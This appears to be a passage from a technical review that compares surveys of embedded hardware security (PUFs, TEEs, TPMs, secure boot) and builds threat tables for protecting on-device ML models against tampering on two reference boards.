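| *Advanced Hardware Security on Embedded Processors* | PUFs, TEEs, microcontrollers and device classes | Only for post-quantum algorithms | In some tables |
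| Ali and colleagues | Six commercial roots of trust | No measurements | Yes, by type of threat |
| Cirne and colleagues | Hardware for device identity | No measurements | Full physical access and unlimited time |
| Li and Merchant | 37 software PUFs | No | No |
| Oesch and colleagues | Eight defences for models on devices | No measurements in the table | Yes, four profiles |

*Advanced Hardware Security on Embedded Processors* is a systematic review, which means it followed fixed search rules and recorded what it excluded. It started with 2,100 records and kept 94 studies, 40 of them on Arm Cortex-M processors. Its limits of 512 KB of flash and 256 KB of RAM match Device A's. This kind of search guards against picking only convenient studies, but it cannot make measurements from different laboratories comparable.

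Two tables in the review give different figures for the performance overhead of a TEE. The first lists the overhead of TrustZone on microcontrollers as "negligible", and the second lists it as 5% to 15%. For Keystone, the RISC-V system, the first gives ±0.7% and the second gives 8% to 20%, although both cite the same paper. The first table separates computation from storage and network work, where Keystone lost 36% to 41% of its speed. The second gives "typical ranges" for secure operations.

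Even on a single board, the overhead can depend on which operations are counted. VECODI added 0.07% to one inference on Device A, or 27% if the total includes preparing the model and signing a proof. An overhead figure is useful only with a list of the operations it covers.

The review has one well-controlled table, which compares post-quantum algorithms on the same Cortex-M4 at 24 MHz, but its "key size" column doesn't specify which key it means. The column lists 2,528 bytes for the smallest version of Dilithium, the scheme standardised as ML-DSA, and the review's advice then wrongly gives this as the size of the public key. The public key is 1,312 bytes, as Chhetri and colleagues report. The larger figure is the size of the private key, which a device that only checks signatures never holds.

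The review's comparison of microcontrollers lists the STM32L5 family as having hardware for AES and public-key arithmetic, but the chip on Device A, which belongs to that family, has neither. The RP2350's entry in the PUF column is "OTP", which is a memory for storing keys, not a PUF. The same row has "yes" for secure boot but omits the chip's revision, which determines which of the published attacks work.

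**Unclear prices.** The review recommends security features for four classes of device, from cheap sensors at $0.50 to $2 up to critical infrastructure at $50 to $200 or more. A note defines these amounts as the added cost of security, but elsewhere the review puts the best added cost for most consumer and industrial products at $1 to $3, so the ranges are more likely to be total prices for parts. The review also adds features in the wrong order for protecting models. It recommends PUF keys for consumer devices but rollback protection only for industrial devices and above, although a stored version number costs almost nothing and prevents rollback, which a PUF key does not.

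The same review describes SRAM PUFs as commercially proven because they are in more than 500 million devices, a figure from an announcement by Intrinsic ID, which sold the technology. Cirne and colleagues, however, found few off-the-shelf components that offer a PUF. Both could be true, since a chip can contain a PUF that the device's designer cannot use. The review also equates the security of an SRAM PUF with PSA Levels 1 to 2, but elsewhere reports that an Intrinsic ID product based on a PUF reached Level 3.

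Li and Merchant warn that their table is not a controlled benchmark. It mixes averages with worst cases, and they recalculated some of the figures themselves. For SRAM start-up designs, the reported share of bits that change between readings ranges from 0 to 9.61%. The zero comes from a design that had already discarded unstable cells, so it is not evidence that the memory itself is more stable.

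The Hamming distance, a common measure for comparing PUFs, can mislead. It is the share of positions in which two responses differ, and for two good PUFs it should be about 50%. If two memory chips each flip 10 of 1,000 cells, in completely different places, their responses differ in only 20 positions, or 2%, so the chips look almost identical. The Jaccard similarity divides the number of flipped cells the chips share by the number that flipped in either one. Here it is zero, which correctly shows that the chips share no flipped cells. Ranking one design's Hamming distance against another's Jaccard similarity would be meaningless.

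Cirne and colleagues state their assumptions clearly and acknowledge that an attacker with unlimited time can eventually defeat any of the hardware they compare. One of their tables lists seven physical countermeasures, including voltage sensors and metal shields. Smart cards, which are a kind of secure element, commonly have all seven, while PUFs have one and TEEs have none. The table is helpful for a buyer worried about thieves, but the owner of Device A is worried about malicious software, which a TEE protects against without any of these countermeasures.

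They focus on identity, and some of their statements about PUFs are too general. They list the need for dedicated hardware as a drawback, though an SRAM PUF uses ordinary memory. They also write that a PUF cannot hold a key generated elsewhere, but the key-binding method lets the owner choose the key.

Ali and colleagues (2023) compare Intel SGX, Arm TrustZone, NXP's Trust Architecture, AMD SEV, Microsoft Pluton and Apple's T2 chip. Several of these protect servers, games consoles or laptops. They say twice that they will cover ten products and compare performance and cost, but they cover six and compare only security. Their notation is better than in most tables because it distinguishes threats that the maker excludes, marked with a cross, from threats for which they found no documentation, marked with an empty box.

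Their entry for TrustZone lists secure boot and secure storage as features, while Cirne and colleagues list the lack of secure storage or a root of trust as a drawback. The surveys disagree because TrustZone itself provides isolation, and the chip maker decides what to add. Device A has both protected storage and a way to start from fixed code, whereas Device B's Secure World has no properly protected memory, so neither entry would be right for both boards.

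Oesch and colleagues come closest to a useful format. Their table lists the attacker profiles each defence addresses, its main contribution and what it leaves open. It has no row for key storage, since a stored key does not defend a model until some check uses it. The table also omits overheads, but in the text they cite a combined chip area and delay overhead of 4.7 to 5.4 times for neural-network circuits protected by masking. They note that research on AI security in devices lacks a consistent basis for comparing attacks and defences across hardware, and ask future studies to report the attacker's effort alongside the overhead. They also warn against assuming that defences which work separately will add up when combined.

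### The case for simple grades

Tables like the one by Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi can be useful at the start of a project, when a manufacturer may not have chosen a chip and has no device to measure. The grades can rule options out. "Limited for very small devices" is enough to drop a TPM from a sensor that costs a dollar, and "weak" is a fair warning against relying on a check that ordinary software can switch off. Requiring measured figures would leave most cells empty, and a reader might take an empty cell for a bad result. *Advanced Hardware Security on Embedded Processors* provides flowcharts for the same purpose and describes them as simplified heuristics.

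This defence justifies using coarse grades to narrow a list, but not to make the final choice. An error in a grade does little harm if the buyer drops only options that are obviously too expensive or too weak. The difference between "strong" and "moderate to strong" is too small to justify choosing one option over another, particularly if the two do different jobs. Grades are also more reliable within one job, such as keeping a key, if the table specifies the attacker.

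A survey can also help readers decide which questions to ask, even if its answers are poor. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi's six criteria would work well if "support for model integrity" were split into a separate criterion for each way of attacking a model.

### Device A, rebuilt

Only some of the survey's five rows fit the two reference devices. Neither device has an FPGA, Device A is too small for Linux containers, and Device B lacks the protected Secure World that a hybrid would normally depend on. The tables below instead use stacks, meaning combinations of anchors that an owner could install.

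Each column is a point where an attacker can change a model or its answer. "Stopped" means the change never takes effect. "Detected" means it can take effect, but the device or another party can find out. "Missed" means neither. The table has no column for a stolen signing key or a bad official update, because every stack would miss a sabotaged model that carries a valid signature.

The verdicts follow from how each mechanism works. Each figure is a published overhead, cited to its source, and a verdict without a figure has no suitable published overhead. An empty cell means the outcome depends on a physical test that nobody seems to have published for that board.

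| Stack on Device A | Attacker | Replacement in storage | Rollback | Change after the check | Forged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check in ordinary software | Software control | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| SRAM PUF key with no protected check | Software control | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Secure boot, model inside the firmware, version counter | Software control | Detected at the next start; 60 ms, scaled from wolfSSL | Detected at the next start | Missed | Missed |
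| Secure boot, with hash and memory lock in the Secure World | Software control | Stopped; 19 ms, Kiri and colleagues | Stopped; same 19 ms check | Stopped; 0.83 ms per inference, Kiri and colleagues | Missed |
| The same, with signed proofs | Software control | Stopped; 19 ms | Stopped; same check | Stopped; 0.83 ms | Detected; 230 ms per proof, Kiri and colleagues |
| The same, with signed proofs | Captured device | | | | Detected if the answer changes after inference; 230 ms |

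Against an attacker who controls the ordinary software, the fourth row is the best starting point because it is the cheapest stack that protects the weights both before and during use. Proofs take 230 milliseconds and are worthwhile only if another device, such as a door lock, checks the signature and acts on the answer. These verdicts assume that the implementer protects the memory before hashing it and blocks direct writes from other parts of the chip.

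Adding a PUF to any of these stacks would not change the verdicts. It could change the start-up time if the device used the PUF key to check a MAC at each start instead of checking the signature. With wolfSSL's fast code, this saves about 14 milliseconds, but rebuilding a PUF key took Kietzmann and colleagues 10 to 20 milliseconds on their boards, so the total time would stay roughly the same. The PUF would save much more if the signature code were as slow as the 457-millisecond call on Device A suggests.

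The table changes when the attacker has the board. A thief who can only connect a debugger or write to the flash gets no further than malicious software, provided the owner has closed the debug port and fixed the start address. But the captured-device profile also includes simple faults, such as a dip in the supply voltage while the chip compares two hashes. No published experiment shows whether Device A's chip withstands such faults, so three cells are empty. *Advanced Hardware Security on Embedded Processors* lists PSA Level 2 for the STM32L5 family, but that rating does not fill the cells because systematic tests against faults and side channels start at Level 3.

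The original RP2350, which has the same type of processor core, gives a reason for caution. Attackers ran unsigned code on it with a voltage fault and without modifying the chip. Software can't repair a boot check that a fault skips, so in this case the owner has to compare chips instead of stacks:

- The review estimates that parts certified to PSA Level 3 add $5 to $15 each. For 10,000 cameras that would be $50,000 to $150,000.
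- The A4 revision of the RP2350 has fixes for the known voltage and electromagnetic attacks, and the chip costs $1.10. Plin's later laser attack on it needed $250,000 of equipment. The memory lock would also have to be rebuilt for this chip, and nobody has published such a version.
- The owner could keep Device A and accept the risk. If the weights are public and each board has its own keys, one captured board harms only the place where it is installed.

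The third option is sensible for a camera that counts visitors but a poor choice for one that opens doors. Signed proofs only partly help against a captured board, because someone who feeds it false pictures gets a valid proof of the model's output for those pictures.

Separate key storage starts to matter if the classifier is private, because a captured board then contains something worth stealing. In that case, a secure element at $0.50 to $2.00 or a PUF becomes a real alternative to fuses. That decision belongs in a table about secrecy and does not fill any of the empty cells above.

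### Device B, rebuilt

Device B's threat statement begins with a captured device. The attacker has the board for a day, with a card reader and a laptop, but does not use fault injection on the chip.

| Stack on Device B | Attacker | Replacement in storage | Rollback | Change after the check | Forged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model, checked by a script on the card | Captured device | Missed | Missed | | Missed |
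| Raspberry Pi's secure boot alone | Captured device | Missed | Missed | | Missed |
| Secure boot, with TPM reports to a verifier | Captured device | Detected; $3 to $8, *Advanced Hardware Security on Embedded Processors* | Detected; same part | | Missed |
| Secure boot, with a hash tree over the model, program and settings | Captured device | Stopped | Missed | | Missed |
| The same, with a version number in OTP | Captured device | Stopped | Stopped; 0.02 ms, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis | | Missed |
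| The same, with a version number in OTP | Software control | Missed until the next start | Missed until the next start | Missed | Missed |

The first two rows show why a list of features is a poor guide. The board has secure boot and the model has a valid signature, but the borrower can still replace the model because the signed boot image contains neither the model file nor the script that checks it.

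Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi would rate a TPM "strong", and on this board it can reveal a swapped or outdated model. But someone has to read its reports, and Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran their board offline. The borrower might also falsify the TPM's measurements. The TPM therefore costs more and offers less than the hash tree, unless the owner needs to know remotely which model each board has loaded.

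The hash tree needs no extra part, but its effect on speed has not been measured on this board. Its checks would probably add little delay, since the slow card already limits how fast the board can load the model. The 0.02 milliseconds is the difference between the two verifiers that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis timed, and it also covers checks on expiry, keys and compatibility. They did not store the version number in OTP, so the difference excludes the time to read it from there.

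No experiment has tested the complete fifth row on a Raspberry Pi. Its verdicts depend on the tree, the boot check and the version number working together as they do separately, an assumption that Oesch and colleagues warn about. An owner can test much of this combination in an afternoon by changing one byte of the model on the card, replacing the root hash, and restoring an older copy of the whole card. The board should refuse to use the model in all three cases.

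The column for changes after the check is empty for the captured device because the evidence is inconclusive. The Rowhammer experiment on the Raspberry Pi required a program running on the board, so it provides little evidence of what someone with physical possession of the board could do.

The best stack for Device B is almost useless once an attacker takes over Linux. The attacker can then load another model from anywhere, change the weights in memory or fake the output. The hash tree still blocks changes to the protected partition, and a restart restores the approved model, but the attacker can exploit the same flaw again. A TPM or secure element would protect its own key but would not stop the processor from running the wrong model.

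The owner would therefore need a different board, one with a working memory controller for its Secure World and software that uses it. The system by Wu and colleagues was designed to keep a model's weights secret and unaltered, and on a NanoPC-T6 it made a language model 0.6% to 6.3% slower after the first word. It does not protect the model's answers once a Normal World program handles them. Porting the design to another board would be a major project, because it includes changes to the driver for the neural processing unit.

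For a board that only answers questions from a local document collection, making it harder for an attacker to control the software may be cheaper. The board can run offline, with one program and no other user accounts. This changes the threat but not the anchors, and the threat statement should record it so that anyone who later connects the board to a network knows that the fifth row no longer applies.
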